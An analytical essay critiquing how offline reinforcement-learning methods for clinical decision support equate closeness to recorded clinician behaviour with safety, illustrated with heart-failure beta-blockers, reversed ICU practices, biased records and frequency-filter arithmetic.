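Yan and colleagues mostly describe the guardian as a check on whether the model is reliable, which they distinguish from physiological safety. But in their outline of the algorithm, they say the same classifier detects "safe state-action pairs", and in the abstract they call the region it marks out "clinically validated". No clinician validated that region, which is defined only by where the density of the records exceeds a threshold. The threshold excludes a fixed share of the clinicians' own decisions. If that share were 5%, one recorded decision in 20 would fall outside the region, even if every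 patient had recovered.

The joint density of states and actions also depends on how common the patient's state is. Suppose only five patients in the records had an unusual condition, and clinicians gave all five the same treatment. SODA-RL's mask would normally keep that treatment, provided the nearest neighbours really are similar patients, because the mask is based on each treatment's share within a state. OGSRL's guardian could reject it because the records contain too few similar patients, even though every clinician chose it.

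Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, make the same move in a different part of medicine. They study patients whose hearts are too weak to supply the body and who depend on a small pump inside the heart. As a patient recovers, clinicians turn the pump down in steps. The learner has to decide when, and Tumay and colleagues adjust its reward by the density p(s, a) of similar records:

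adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ · ( τ − log p(s, a) )

Where the density is low, the bracket is positive and the reward falls. They write that this discourages the policy from exploring "unsafe areas". That is probably true in the case they have in mind, because the records are thin for unstable patients on low pump support, and a clinician would have good reason not to turn the pump down for someone unstable. But the formula contains no information about stability, so it would lower the reward just as much for a stable patient whose clinicians were slow to turn the pump down out of habit.

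Where the density is high, the bracket is negative and the reward rises, so an action earns a bonus for being common. If two pump settings do a patient equal good and clinicians used one ten times as often, that one scores higher by 2.3λ. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge the bonus and include a term for it in their performance guarantee. The no-evidence claim justifies distrusting estimates based on little data, but it does not justify this bonus, because having more data on a treatment does not make it better for the patient. Tumay and colleagues report 28% more reward than other offline methods in a simulator that they also trained on data from past patients.

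In their experiments with OGSRL, Yan and colleagues directly tested whether closeness to the records brings safety by measuring both. CQL with the guardian was the policy closest to clinicians, choosing nearly the same treatment 91% of the time. Compared with standard care, it reduced the number of steps with dangerously low oxygen by 59%. But it increased the number with too little urine output, as did the three other variants of CQL, with or without the guardian. Yan and colleagues suggest that oxygen responds quickly to treatment, while urine output depends on slower effects of fluids, which these learners did not model. The version with the medical limits written in reduced both problems. So did a model-based learner with the guardian alone, which improved urine output by almost as much.

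## Why an action can be missing from the records

Clinicians sometimes avoid an action because it would harm their patients. But a treatment can also be missing from a hospital's records because the hospital saw too few patients who might have needed it, or because the drug was not yet on sale. Clinicians also sometimes avoid a treatment because they mistakenly fear it is harmful, as they did with beta-blockers in heart failure.

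### Beta-blockers in heart failure

A failing heart pumps too weakly to supply the body, which responds by releasing adrenaline-like hormones that make the heart work harder. Beta-blockers block the effect of these hormones, which slows the heart, lowers blood pressure and weakens each beat. Giving them to patients whose hearts already pumped too weakly therefore seemed reckless. According to Lorenz and Ravens (2025), in *Finn Waagstein and the paradigm shift in the treatment of heart failure*, a medical student who suggested it in the 1960s would have failed the pharmacology exam.

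Waagstein, a young cardiologist in Gothenburg, tried a beta-blocker in the early 1970s on a patient with a pulse of 120 and fluid in the lungs, after oxygen, morphine and diuretics had failed. Small repeated doses brought the pulse down to 70, and the lungs improved within minutes. His team then added a beta-blocker to the usual drugs of seven patients with advanced heart failure. All seven improved, but other cardiologists called the team insane. Sceptics attributed the improvement to spontaneous recovery, so the team took patients off the drug. The patients got worse, then improved again when they restarted it. Even so, Waagstein struggled to fund a large trial. Drug companies worried about the reputation of beta-blockers as blood-pressure drugs, and a newer class of drugs, the ACE inhibitors, was getting the attention.

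The large trials came more than two decades later. *The Cardiac Insufficiency Bisoprolol Study II (CIBIS-II)* (1999) compared the beta-blocker bisoprolol with a placebo in 2,647 patients who were already on standard treatment. Over an average of 1.3 years, 11.8% of the bisoprolol group died, compared with 17.3% of the placebo group, or one fewer death for every 18 patients treated. MERIT-HF, reported in *Effect of metoprolol CR/XL in chronic heart failure* (1999), found the same relative reduction in deaths with another beta-blocker. The table adds two later trials from *Landmark clinical trials shaping contemporary guideline-directed medical therapy for heart failure*, a review by Tkaczyszyn, Kapłon-Cieślicka and colleagues (2026).

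| Trial and drug | Patients | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Relative risk of death (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIBIS-II, bisoprolol | 2,647 | 156 | 228 | 0.66 (0.54–0.81) |
| MERIT-HF, metoprolol | 3,991 | 145 | 217 | 0.66 (0.53–0.81) |
| COPERNICUS, carvedilol | 2,289 | 130 | 190 | 0.65 (0.52–0.81) |
| BEST, bucindolol | 2,708 | 411 | 449 | 0.90 (0.78–1.02) |

The organisers stopped both 1999 trials early, which tends to exaggerate a benefit. The exaggeration is probably modest here because each trial had more than 350 deaths.

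The old fear had a basis, because beta-blockers weaken the heartbeat at first, which can tip a patient into acute failure. *The Use of β-Blockers in Heart Failure with Reduced Ejection Fraction* attributes the drugs' slow acceptance to this effect. The trials worked around it by enrolling stable patients and raising the dose gradually. CIBIS-II started patients on 1.25 mg a day and raised the dose to at most 10 mg, while MERIT-HF started on 12.5 or 25 mg and aimed for 200 mg over eight weeks. The CIBIS-II researchers warned against applying their result to people with the most severe symptoms who had recently been unstable. So doctors had reason to fear a full dose in an unstable patient, but were wrong to extend that fear to a small, slowly rising dose in a stable one. A dataset that records only whether a patient received a beta-blocker treats these as the same action.

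### Other causes of absence

Some actions are missing from the records because everyone still accepts that they are dangerous. Metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, can build up in patients whose kidneys have nearly failed, so guidelines tell doctors not to start it when kidney function is below a certain level. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) included this rule and three similar ones in a study of 1,302,461 clinic visits by 71,863 people with diabetes in Singapore. Doctors complied with the metformin rule 99.6% of the time. This is weaker evidence of avoidance than it looks, because doctors seldom started any drug. They changed nothing in 64.0% of visits, and a doctor who never changed anything would comply 100% of the time. To show that doctors avoid metformin in kidney disease, we would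 also need to know how often they start it in patients with healthy kidneys.

A protocol can rule out an action even if no one thinks it harmful. *The Combination of Beta-Blockers and ACE Inhibitors Across the Spectrum* explains that the beta-blocker trials required patients to already be on standard treatment, which included an ACE inhibitor, so patients typically got the ACE inhibitor first. Records of patients treated that way cannot show what happens when the beta-blocker comes first. Researchers later tested the reverse order in CIBIS III, a trial of 1,010 patients. Lorenz and Ravens cite a 2024 review by Packer and colleagues, who concluded that the order doesn't matter as long as patients start all the recommended drugs within weeks of diagnosis.

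A drug may be missing from the records because it was not yet on sale. In 2014, the PARADIGM-HF trial compared a new combination, sacubitril/valsartan, with the ACE inhibitor enalapril in 8,442 patients with heart failure. Tkaczyszyn and colleagues report that 22% of patients on the new drug died of cardiovascular causes or were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 27% on enalapril. *Trends in Medical and Device Therapies Following Incident Heart Failure in Denmark* reports that patients there first received a drug of this class in 2015, when 0.1% of those with new heart failure got one. A filter built on Danish records up to 2014 would have barred sacubitril/valsartan for every patient.

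Cost and lack of time can also keep an action out of the records. Duke Health reported that 55% of patients in its study of beta-blocker use took atenolol, a generic, in 1995, and that 37% still did in 2002. Current guidelines recommend four beta-blockers for heart failure, and atenolol is not one of them. Patients may have taken it because it was inexpensive, but whatever the reason, they were not getting the better-tested drugs. In the Singapore data, doctors left treatment unchanged at 51.2% of visits where the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was above the 7% target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that consultations were too short, or that primary care doctors lacked the expertise to step up treatment.

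Habit can keep clinicians from using a treatment for years after evidence shows that it works. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. *The Underutilization of cardiac medications of proven benefit, 1990 to 2002* reports that warfarin was used in 12% of these patients' visits in the United States in 1990, 41% in 1995 and 58% in 2001. Warfarin can cause serious bleeding, but that risk alone can't explain the low use in 1990, because the drug was no safer in 2001.

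Sometimes an action is missing because the records include too few similar patients. A hospital might see three pregnant women with septic shock in ten years. Their charts could not cover all 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses at each stage of the illness, even if the doctors thought every combination reasonable.

Finally, a treatment recorded in the charts can be lost when researchers code the data. For SODA-RL, Futoma and colleagues counted fluids only if a patient received at least 200 mL within an hour, so they coded 150 mL, or a larger volume given more slowly, as no fluid. They also converted five different vasopressors to a single dose scale. If doctors never gave one of the five to patients with a racing heart, the coded data would not show that they avoided it.

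Coding can also make a rare treatment look common. *Retrospective evaluation of utilization patterns of beta blocker therapy* covers about 1,700 people with heart failure in one American health plan. In 2002, 40% of them filled a prescription for a beta-blocker, which is common enough to pass almost any filter. But fewer than 45% of these patients got one of the two drugs approved for heart failure, and most who did never reached the target dose. So fewer than 10% of the plan's heart failure patients got the treatment tested in the trials. *Diagnostic tests, drug prescriptions, and follow-up patterns after incident heart failure* describes a British cohort of 93,000. In 2014, 72% of eligible patients in this cohort got a beta-blocker within three months of diagnosis, but the average dose over the first year was 29% of the recommended one. An algorithm that learned doses from such records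 would have little data on the recommended dose.

### Structural and chance violations of positivity

Positivity, the requirement that clinicians had some chance of giving each evaluated action, can fail in two ways, and the remedies differ.

A *structural* violation occurs when clinicians never take the action for such patients, so the true π_b(a | s) is zero. The hospital may not stock the drug, or a strict rule may forbid it. More charts from the same hospital and years won't help. The researcher can limit the claim to policies that don't use the action, exclude these patients, or use evidence from elsewhere.

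A *chance* violation occurs when clinicians do sometimes give the action, but the records happen to contain no case. If a share p of similar patients get the action, and the n recorded patients are independent, the probability that none of them got it is

P(no case) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of similar patients get an action, the chance that it never appears in the records is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, with 100 records, and about 5% with 300. More records help, and so does pooling patients in neighbouring states if the action works much the same way in all of them.

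A filter that requires several recorded cases of an action removes far more than the actions that were never recorded. SODA-RL's mask, at its middle setting, keeps an action only if it appears in at least 3 of the 100 most similar recorded states. The last column gives the chance that this mask removes an action that clinicians use.

| True share of similar patients who get the action | No case in 100 | No case in 300 | Fewer than 3 cases in 100 |
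| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 92% |
| 3% | 5% | 0.01% | 42% |
| 5% | 0.6% | under 0.01% | 12% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

These figures are, if anything, too low. Several of the 100 most similar states may be successive hours of one patient's stay, in which case the sample contains fewer than 100 independent decisions.

The same formula gives an upper limit. If an action never occurs in n independent records, the true share of patients who receive it could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 records, that is 3%. In a region with 10,000 such patients, up to about 300 could be getting a treatment that appears nowhere in the data.

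Researchers cannot tell from a count of zero alone which kind of violation produced it. A structural zero also does not by itself show that an action is dangerous, since the true probability is zero both for a drug that would kill the patient and for one that no one has invented yet. If researchers group patients into broad states, they can hide a structural zero, as in the earlier example of fluids and heart failure. Narrower states contain fewer patients each, so more of the zeros are due to chance.

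### What a filter would have done to beta-blockers

Surveys of prescribing from before 1999 give a rough idea of how these methods would have treated beta-blockers. *Temporal trends in pharmacotherapy for congestive heart failure* found that 2.1% of patients at one American academic centre were taking them in 1990 and 15.7% in 1995. The samples were probably small, because a difference that large had a p-value of only 0.031. *Patterns of medication use in patients with heart failure* found a higher rate, 18%, in a registry of 5,999 patients from the late 1980s, some of whom had hearts that contracted normally. Danish doctors prescribed beta-blockers to 15.5% of new patients in 1996. Hospitals in Worcester, Massachusetts, discharged 23% of patients on one in 1995 and 67% in 2004, according to *Trends in the Medical Management of Patients With Heart Failure*.

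Suppose the only choice is whether to give a beta-blocker, and all patients are in the same state. The table shows the results of applying SODA-RL's mask, again with a minimum of 3 cases in 100, and BCQ, with its usual threshold of 0.3. BCQ compares this threshold with the drug's share of cases divided by the share of the more common choice.

| Records | Share on a beta-blocker | Chance that the SODA-RL mask removes it | BCQ ratio and verdict |
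| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US academic centre, 1990 | 2.1% | 65% | 0.02, barred |
| US academic centre, 1995 | 15.7% | under 0.01% | 0.19, barred |
| Registry, late 1980s | 18% | under 0.01% | 0.22, barred |
| Denmark, 1996 | 15.5% | under 0.01% | 0.18, barred |
| Worcester, 1995 | 23% | under 0.01% | 0.299, barred |
| Worcester, 2004 | 67% | under 0.01% | 1, allowed |

SODA-RL's mask would probably have removed beta-blockers if it had been based on the academic centre's records from 1990. It would have kept them if it had been based on the 1995 records, although the drugs had the same effect on the heart in both years. BCQ would have barred them with any set of records from before the two 1999 trials.

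The real result would have depended on how researchers defined the states. Doctors who followed the textbooks would have given beta-blockers mainly to patients whose hearts still contracted well, for high blood pressure or chest pain. If the states had distinguished patients by how well their hearts contracted, the mask would have kept the drug for those patients and removed it for people with weak hearts, the group in which the trials found fewer deaths with beta-blockers. This is a guess about prescribing in the 1980s, based on what the textbooks taught.

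Even if the treatment had passed the filter, a learner that scored patients over a few days would have detected the early weakening of the heartbeat and missed the later gain in survival.

### Action imbalance and the cost of deletion

*Action imbalance* means that clinicians choose a few actions very often and others hardly ever. In the Singapore diabetes data, Nambiar and colleagues sorted treatment into 13 options. The most common, no change, made up 64.0% of visits, and the rarest made up 0.01%, or about 130 of 1.3 million visits. In their sepsis data from MIMIC-III, the most common of the 25 dose combinations made up 27.1% of decisions and the rarest 1.9%. The sepsis data look more even partly because researchers usually define dose levels as quartiles of what clinicians gave, so each level gets a similar share by construction. These percentages are averages over all patients, so an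 action can be much rarer in a particular patient state.

Nambiar and colleagues then trained CQL, which penalises rare actions, on data like these and checked how often it recommended stepping up treatment for patients above the blood-sugar target. The doctors had stepped up treatment in 40.3% of those visits and CQL recommended it in 37.8%, so CQL reproduced the inertia in the records and made it slightly worse. Perera and colleagues ask more generally whether policies that seem to beat past practice are really a complex imitation of its flaws.

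As a remedy, Nambiar and colleagues resampled the training data so that all 13 options were equally common. CQL then recommended stepping up treatment in 76.1% of the visits where blood sugar was above target. That may be too often, since doctors have good reasons to accept higher blood sugar in some frail patients. Compliance with one of the safety rules, against starting a sulphonylurea in patients over 70, fell from 98.7% to 93.1%. Resampling made CQL more likely to recommend rare actions, whether they were rare because consultations were short or because the actions were dangerous.

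It also added no information. To bring the rarest option up to an equal share, the researchers had to multiply its frequency by 776, reusing fewer than 80 training visits hundreds of times each. CQL then treats the option as well documented, although all the evidence about its effects still comes from those few visits.

Resampling raised the policy's estimated value from 3.7 to 5.7. With the four safety rules enforced, the resampled version scored 4.7 and plain CQL still scored 3.7. The resampled score varied by about 1.7 between random splits of the data, so the gain is too uncertain to show that deleting or penalising rare actions had harmed patients. The evidence of harm comes from the beta-blocker trials, which randomised patients to a treatment that doctors had avoided and counted the deaths.

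### Finding out why an action is missing

The easiest check is to compare hospitals and periods. If one hospital never uses a drug and another gives it to a fifth of similar patients, the doctors at both can't all be avoiding it for the same good reason. A sudden rise in a drug's use suggests that its availability or doctors' opinion of it changed. Beta-blocker use in Worcester almost tripled between 1995 and 2004, and in Denmark it rose from 15.5% in 1996 to 70.6% in 2019, after the trials had changed doctors' minds.

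Estimated treatment probabilities can show which patients are less likely to be treated. When clinicians withhold a treatment because of a known danger, its probability tends to drop sharply at a medical threshold, such as a level of kidney function. Other causes leave different patterns. In Worcester, women were less likely to get a beta-blocker, though being a woman is not a reason to withhold one. Patients with obstructive lung disease were also less likely to get one, which is easier to explain because beta-blockers can narrow the airways. But these patients also got fewer ACE inhibitors, which do not narrow the airways, so concern for their lungs may not be the whole explanation.

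Nambiar and colleagues estimated the behaviour policy with logistic regression, which gives every action a probability above zero, even a drug that the hospital has never stocked. A researcher who looked only at the fitted probabilities could mistake a structural violation for a rare action, so it is better to look at the raw counts as well.

Approval dates and formulary records, which list the drugs a hospital stocks, can sometimes establish why a treatment is missing. American regulators approved carvedilol for heart failure only in 1997, so its absence from earlier heart failure records can be explained without reference to the patients. Old protocols can also show that doctors were following a fixed order of treatment.

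Researchers can also ask clinicians. HealthDay's *Beta-blockers Underused in Heart Treatment* (2002) describes a survey in which 87% of 400 Pennsylvania doctors knew that beta-blockers were effective in heart failure. Only 38% of the patients who could benefit were getting them. Widespread doubt that the drugs work can't explain a gap that large, though a doctor who believes they work may still worry about giving them to a particular patient.

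Even if these checks show that clinicians avoided an action because they feared it would cause harm, the clinicians may have been wrong. Cardiologists in 1975 would have said that beta-blockers were dangerous for patients with heart failure, which was wrong for stable patients.

### Is a filter still prudent when the cause is unknown?

Defenders of filters can reply that none of this matters in practice. If we don't know why clinicians avoid an action, a computer should not recommend it, and a mistake with a real patient may be irreversible.

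If a treatment never appears in the records, they contain no outcomes for it, so they can't show that it is harmful. Sparse records are still a good reason not to recommend a treatment. In 1990, a system that recommended beta-blockers to every patient with heart failure based on a few charts would have been irresponsible, and some of those patients might have died from a full first dose.

If clinicians avoid harmful actions more often than harmless ones, an action's absence from the records is evidence of harm, but this evidence is weak when many harmless actions are also missing. Suppose that 20% of possible actions are harmful, that clinicians avoid all of these, and that 60% of the harmless ones are missing for other reasons. Then 20 of every 68 missing actions are harmful, so learning that an action is missing raises the probability of harm from 20% to 29%. Even this small rise depends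 on the assumption that clinicians recognise harmful actions, which is the claim in question.

A promising treatment whose effects are unknown is a candidate for a careful trial, whereas believing a treatment is harmful is a reason to refuse to fund one. Waagstein's colleagues believed the treatment was harmful, which helped to delay the trials by more than two decades. Patients were also at risk during the delay. In CIBIS-II, the placebo group received the standard treatment, which a filter would have permitted, and 228 of its 1,320 patients died.

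## When recorded practice is itself harmful

Standard treatment for heart failure in the 1990s lacked a useful drug, but the drugs it included helped. Other common treatments have turned out to kill patients. Researchers who call a policy safe because it stays close to what clinicians did are assuming that observed practice is safe, and randomised trials have shown several times that this assumption can be wrong.

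### Four common treatments that did worse in trials

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that doctors often gave such patients drugs to suppress the extra beats. Their trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), first tried the drugs on every patient. By March 1989, a drug had suppressed the extra beats in 75% of 2,309 patients, and the researchers randomly assigned only those patients to the drug or a placebo. After a mean of ten months, NEJM Journal Watch reports, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. So the drugs more than doubled the death rate, even though they had suppressed the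 extra beats in these patients.

In acute respiratory distress syndrome, the lungs become inflamed and fill with fluid, and most patients need a ventilator. Clinicians traditionally set it to deliver 10 to 15 mL of air per kilogram of body weight with each breath (ARDS Network, 2000, *Ventilation with Lower Tidal Volumes as Compared with Traditional Tidal Volumes*). The network suspected that such large breaths overstretched the lungs, and compared 12 mL with 6 mL per kilogram in 861 patients. Arroliga (2000), one of the investigators, reports that 39.8% died with the larger breaths and 31.0% with the smaller ones. Critics replied that many clinicians already used less than 12 mL, and the trial does provide less evidence about their patients.

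Hydroxyethyl starch is an intravenous fluid designed to stay in the blood vessels longer than salt solution does. *Hydroxyethyl Starch 130/0.42 versus Ringer's Acetate in Severe Sepsis* (Perner, Haase and colleagues, 2012) reports the 6S trial, which compared the starch with a salt solution in 798 patients. More patients died in the starch group, and more needed dialysis (22% compared with 16%).

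Tight glucose control means giving insulin to keep blood sugar close to normal. Many intensive care units adopted it after a 2001 trial in one Belgian surgical unit found that it reduced deaths. The NICE-SUGAR investigators (2009), in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*, then randomised 6,104 patients to a target of either 81–108 mg/dL or at most 180 mg/dL. In the tightly controlled group, more patients died and severe low blood sugar was more common (6.8% versus 0.5%).

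| Trial | Common practice | Alternative | Deaths with common practice | Deaths with alternative | Extra deaths per 100 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAST | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | 8.3% | 3.5% | 4.8 |
| ARDS Network | 12 mL per kg | 6 mL per kg | 39.8% | 31.0% | 8.8 |
| 6S | Starch | Salt solution | 50.5% | 43.0% | 7.5 |
| NICE-SUGAR | 81–108 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL or less | 27.5% | 24.9% | 2.6 |

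The organisers of CAST and the ARDS Network trial stopped early, so the true differences may be somewhat smaller.

These four examples are famous because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often common practice fails. For *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) read every original article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice did no better than a simpler or older alternative, a result they call a reversal. Another 138 articles supported the practice, and 79 were inconclusive. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) later found 396 reversals in more than 3,000 randomised trials from three leading journals.

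The count shows that common use doesn't prove a practice is safe. The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, though, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and editors at a leading journal prefer surprising results. A reversed practice may also be merely useless, whereas the four in the table caused deaths.

### Why clinicians did not notice

A cardiologist in the 1980s with 20 patients like those in CAST could have learned little from them about how the trial's drugs affected survival. One-year survival was 95% on placebo and 90% on the drugs, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), so the cardiologist should expect one death a year without the drugs and two with them. But 39% of cardiologists who prescribed the drugs would see at most one death, and 26% of those who did not would see two or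 more.

The deaths also looked like the result of heart disease rather than the drug. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye's article on the trial's interim results, reports a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from arrhythmia, which is how doctors would expect someone with a damaged heart and an irregular heartbeat to die. A doctor could easily have concluded that the patient had needed the drug sooner.

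Even a formal study could miss the harm. A pilot for CAST compared four drugs with a placebo in 500 patients. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the pilot as too small to show an effect on mortality. With 100 patients per group and the survival rates above, a harmful drug's group would have about an 11% chance of having no more deaths than the placebo group. The difference in NICE-SUGAR is even harder to detect. A trial would need about 9,000 patients for an 80% chance of finding it, and a unit that treats 500 such patients a year would take 18 years to see that many.

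Meanwhile, the measurements clinicians could see were improving. The extra heartbeats disappeared, insulin lowered blood sugar, and large breaths improved patients' oxygen levels in the first days on the ventilator. A measurement that stands in for the outcome is called a *surrogate*. A learner rewarded for improving a surrogate will make the clinicians' mistake more consistently than they did. If the reward in CAST had been a steady heart rhythm, the drugs would have looked close to perfect.

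*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) used records of 47,144 intensive care stays to learn a policy for giving eight sedatives and painkillers. When the researchers rewarded only pain reduction, the policy favoured actions associated with higher mortality up to 30 days after discharge. The association was modest, and the researchers say it may not be causal, but it is still a good reason to include survival in the reward.

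### What a frequency filter does with a harmful treatment

A filter based on how often clinicians use a treatment will keep a harmful treatment if it is common. It may also remove a better but less common alternative, even when the records contain good evidence for it.

Suppose clinicians gave large breaths to 9,800 of 10,000 similar patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome and small breaths to the other 200. Suppose also that the patients died at the rates in the ARDS Network trial and that there was no confounding. Under the AI Clinician's reward scheme, the reward would average 20 for large breaths and 38 for small ones. Even with only 200 patients given small breaths, a difference this large would be unlikely to be due to chance.

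All four rules described earlier permit large breaths. BCQ bars small breaths because they were used only 0.02 times as often as large ones (200 versus 9,800). SODA-RL's mask requires at least 3 cases in 100, which removes small breaths in about two-thirds of the neighbourhoods it examines. CQL, with λ = 0.1, values small breaths at −82 and large breaths at 23, so it recommends large breaths, which kill more people. Only SPIBB switches to small breaths, because it counts patients instead of comparing shares.

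More data in the same proportions would not change the results for BCQ and CQL, because BCQ's ratio and CQL's penalty would stay the same. With a million patients, 20,000 would have received small breaths, and a lack of evidence cannot justify excluding a treatment given to that many people.

If both options are common in the records, such as giving or withholding a drug after a heart attack, a learner rewarded for survival can find the safer one unless confounding biases its estimates. But it can only choose between options that are coded separately. The AI Clinician groups colloids, such as starch, with salt solutions as "fluids", so no filter could remove one without the other.

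### Unequal care

The average patient may be well treated while some groups are not, as in Worcester, where women were less likely to get a beta-blocker. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) notes that recorded treatment decisions can also depend on insurance status. A policy that imitates those decisions will continue the pattern.

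A filter can widen the gap. Suppose clinicians give a drug to 30% of men and 20% of equally ill women, and the recorded state includes sex. BCQ's ratio is 30/70, or 0.43, for men, which passes the usual threshold of 0.3, but 20/80, or 0.25, for women, which fails. The learned policy can then give the drug to every man and no woman, however well the drug works. Leaving sex out of the state would fix this example, since the pooled ratio of 0.33 passes. In real records, though, body weight and other variables would still partly indicate a patient's sex.

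Biased measurements are harder to deal with. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment affects the reading. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken at nearly the same time. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which looks acceptable, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

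If clinicians trusted oximeter readings that were too high, they would have withheld oxygen from some Black patients who needed it. An algorithm trained on the records uses the same wrong readings as the patient's state, so it cannot distinguish these patients from others who are fine. Checking whether it treats patients with the same reading alike would not reveal the problem. Even a safety limit taken from medicine can be affected by the error. Yan and colleagues penalise oxygen saturation below 92%, but if the saturation is measured by an oximeter, the penalty will miss low oxygen more often in Black patients.

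### Copying the withdrawal of treatment

Some decisions are right for the patient but harmful when a model copies them. When clinicians and a family agree to stop prolonging a patient's life, the clinicians withdraw vasopressors, often while lactate is very high. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) argue that sepsis records do not label these decisions, so a model may learn to reduce treatment as a patient gets sicker. They call this *toxic mimicry*.

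Researchers trained one model on MIMIC-III to imitate clinicians' doses, using each patient's condition and previous doses. They trained a second model with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and did not show it previous doses. They then set every test patient's lactate to each of 15 levels, from low to extremely high, and left everything else unchanged. Guidelines call for more intensive treatment when lactate is high. As lactate rose, the second model raised its doses by about 10%, while the imitating model cut its doses by about 15% before partly reversing the cut at the highest levels.

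The imitator gave the more worrying response, but it had scored better than the second model on the usual measures. Its average squared error in predicting clinicians' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for the second model, and its estimated value was slightly higher, at 65.3 compared with 63.4.

Ren and Liao's explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing patients in palliative care and retraining. Their test also gave the imitator patients with extreme lactate and unchanged past doses. This combination may be very rare in real records, so the imitator's response could be an extrapolation error. They also write in their abstract that the imitator reduced vasopressors, but the test measured fluids and vasopressors together.

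### Writing the hazards down

Researchers can also specify harmful decisions in advance and count how often clinicians make them. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for sepsis with four scenarios based on expert opinion and earlier research. Two of the scenarios involve central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is. All pressures are in mmHg.

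| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure 55 or lower, central venous pressure 5 or lower | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
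| Mean arterial pressure 75 or higher, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated, central venous pressure 15 or higher | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Clinicians made one of these hazardous decisions at about 2.2% of the 984,269 recorded decision points. The rate is low mainly because most patients were not in these conditions. When blood pressure was dangerously low, clinicians usually made the hazardous decision. The low overall rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the view of Futoma and colleagues that clinicians very rarely act unsafely.

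A frequency filter would therefore keep three of the four. Coding the doses into 25 actions would split each decision among as many as five of them, but at least one would still have a share above 7%. The filter would probably remove only the maximum vasopressor dose at high blood pressure.

The AI Clinician made 6% fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians overall, although the difference in the third scenario was not statistically significant. After Festor and colleagues retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision, it made 12% fewer than clinicians. That is a small improvement for a system penalised for these decisions, and it still made 18,929 of them. One possible reason is that the AI Clinician groups patients into broad states, which may mix people with low and normal blood pressure. A hard rule applied to each patient's actual blood pressure would have prevented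 all the hazardous decisions.

Some of the clinicians' decisions classed as hazardous were probably sensible. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with low SOFA scores and low lactate, who were otherwise fairly well. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients at the end of life but expect that some remained. They also mention patients with bleeding around the brain, who may need unusually high blood pressure. They did not check whether patients fared worse after the hazardous decisions. The team that chose the scenarios included people who had built the AI Clinician.

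A more basic objection is that nobody knows the right treatment for sepsis, so any list of hazards is subjective. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which tested how clinicians respond to unsafe computer advice in a simulated unit, raises this objection to its own scenarios. It answers that the researchers designed the advice to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and that an independent panel agreed. But clinicians can agree and be wrong. In 1975 most cardiologists would have listed beta-blockers for heart failure as a hazard, and they are now a standard treatment. Trials have also left open whether early fluids should be generous or restricted, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. Giving the maximum dose of fluid to someone who has already accumulated 10 litres is more clearly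 a hazard. A written list is most useful for such clear cases, and it has the advantage that anyone can read and dispute it.

### Medical dead-ends

Another approach uses deaths in the records to work out which treatments to avoid. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead-end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever clinicians do next. The paper criticises methods that keep a policy close to recorded behaviour, because that behaviour may be poor. Killian told MIT News that learning what to avoid takes less data than learning the best treatment.

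They estimate two value functions, both without discounting. The first, Q_D, comes from a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. If clinicians choose the best treatment at every later step, −Q_D(s, a) is the probability that the patient dies after action a, so it is the lowest risk of death still achievable. The second, Q_R, comes from a reward of +1 if the patient recovers, and gives the highest achievable chance of recovery. A policy π then has to satisfy

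π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

If a treatment leaves at least an 80% risk of death, Q_D is −0.8 and the policy may choose the treatment at most 20% of the time. In a dead-end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment. If every patient eventually either dies or recovers, Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D, so exact values of Q_R would add no information. Fatemi and colleagues train a separate neural network for each function so that they can use one to check the other for errors.

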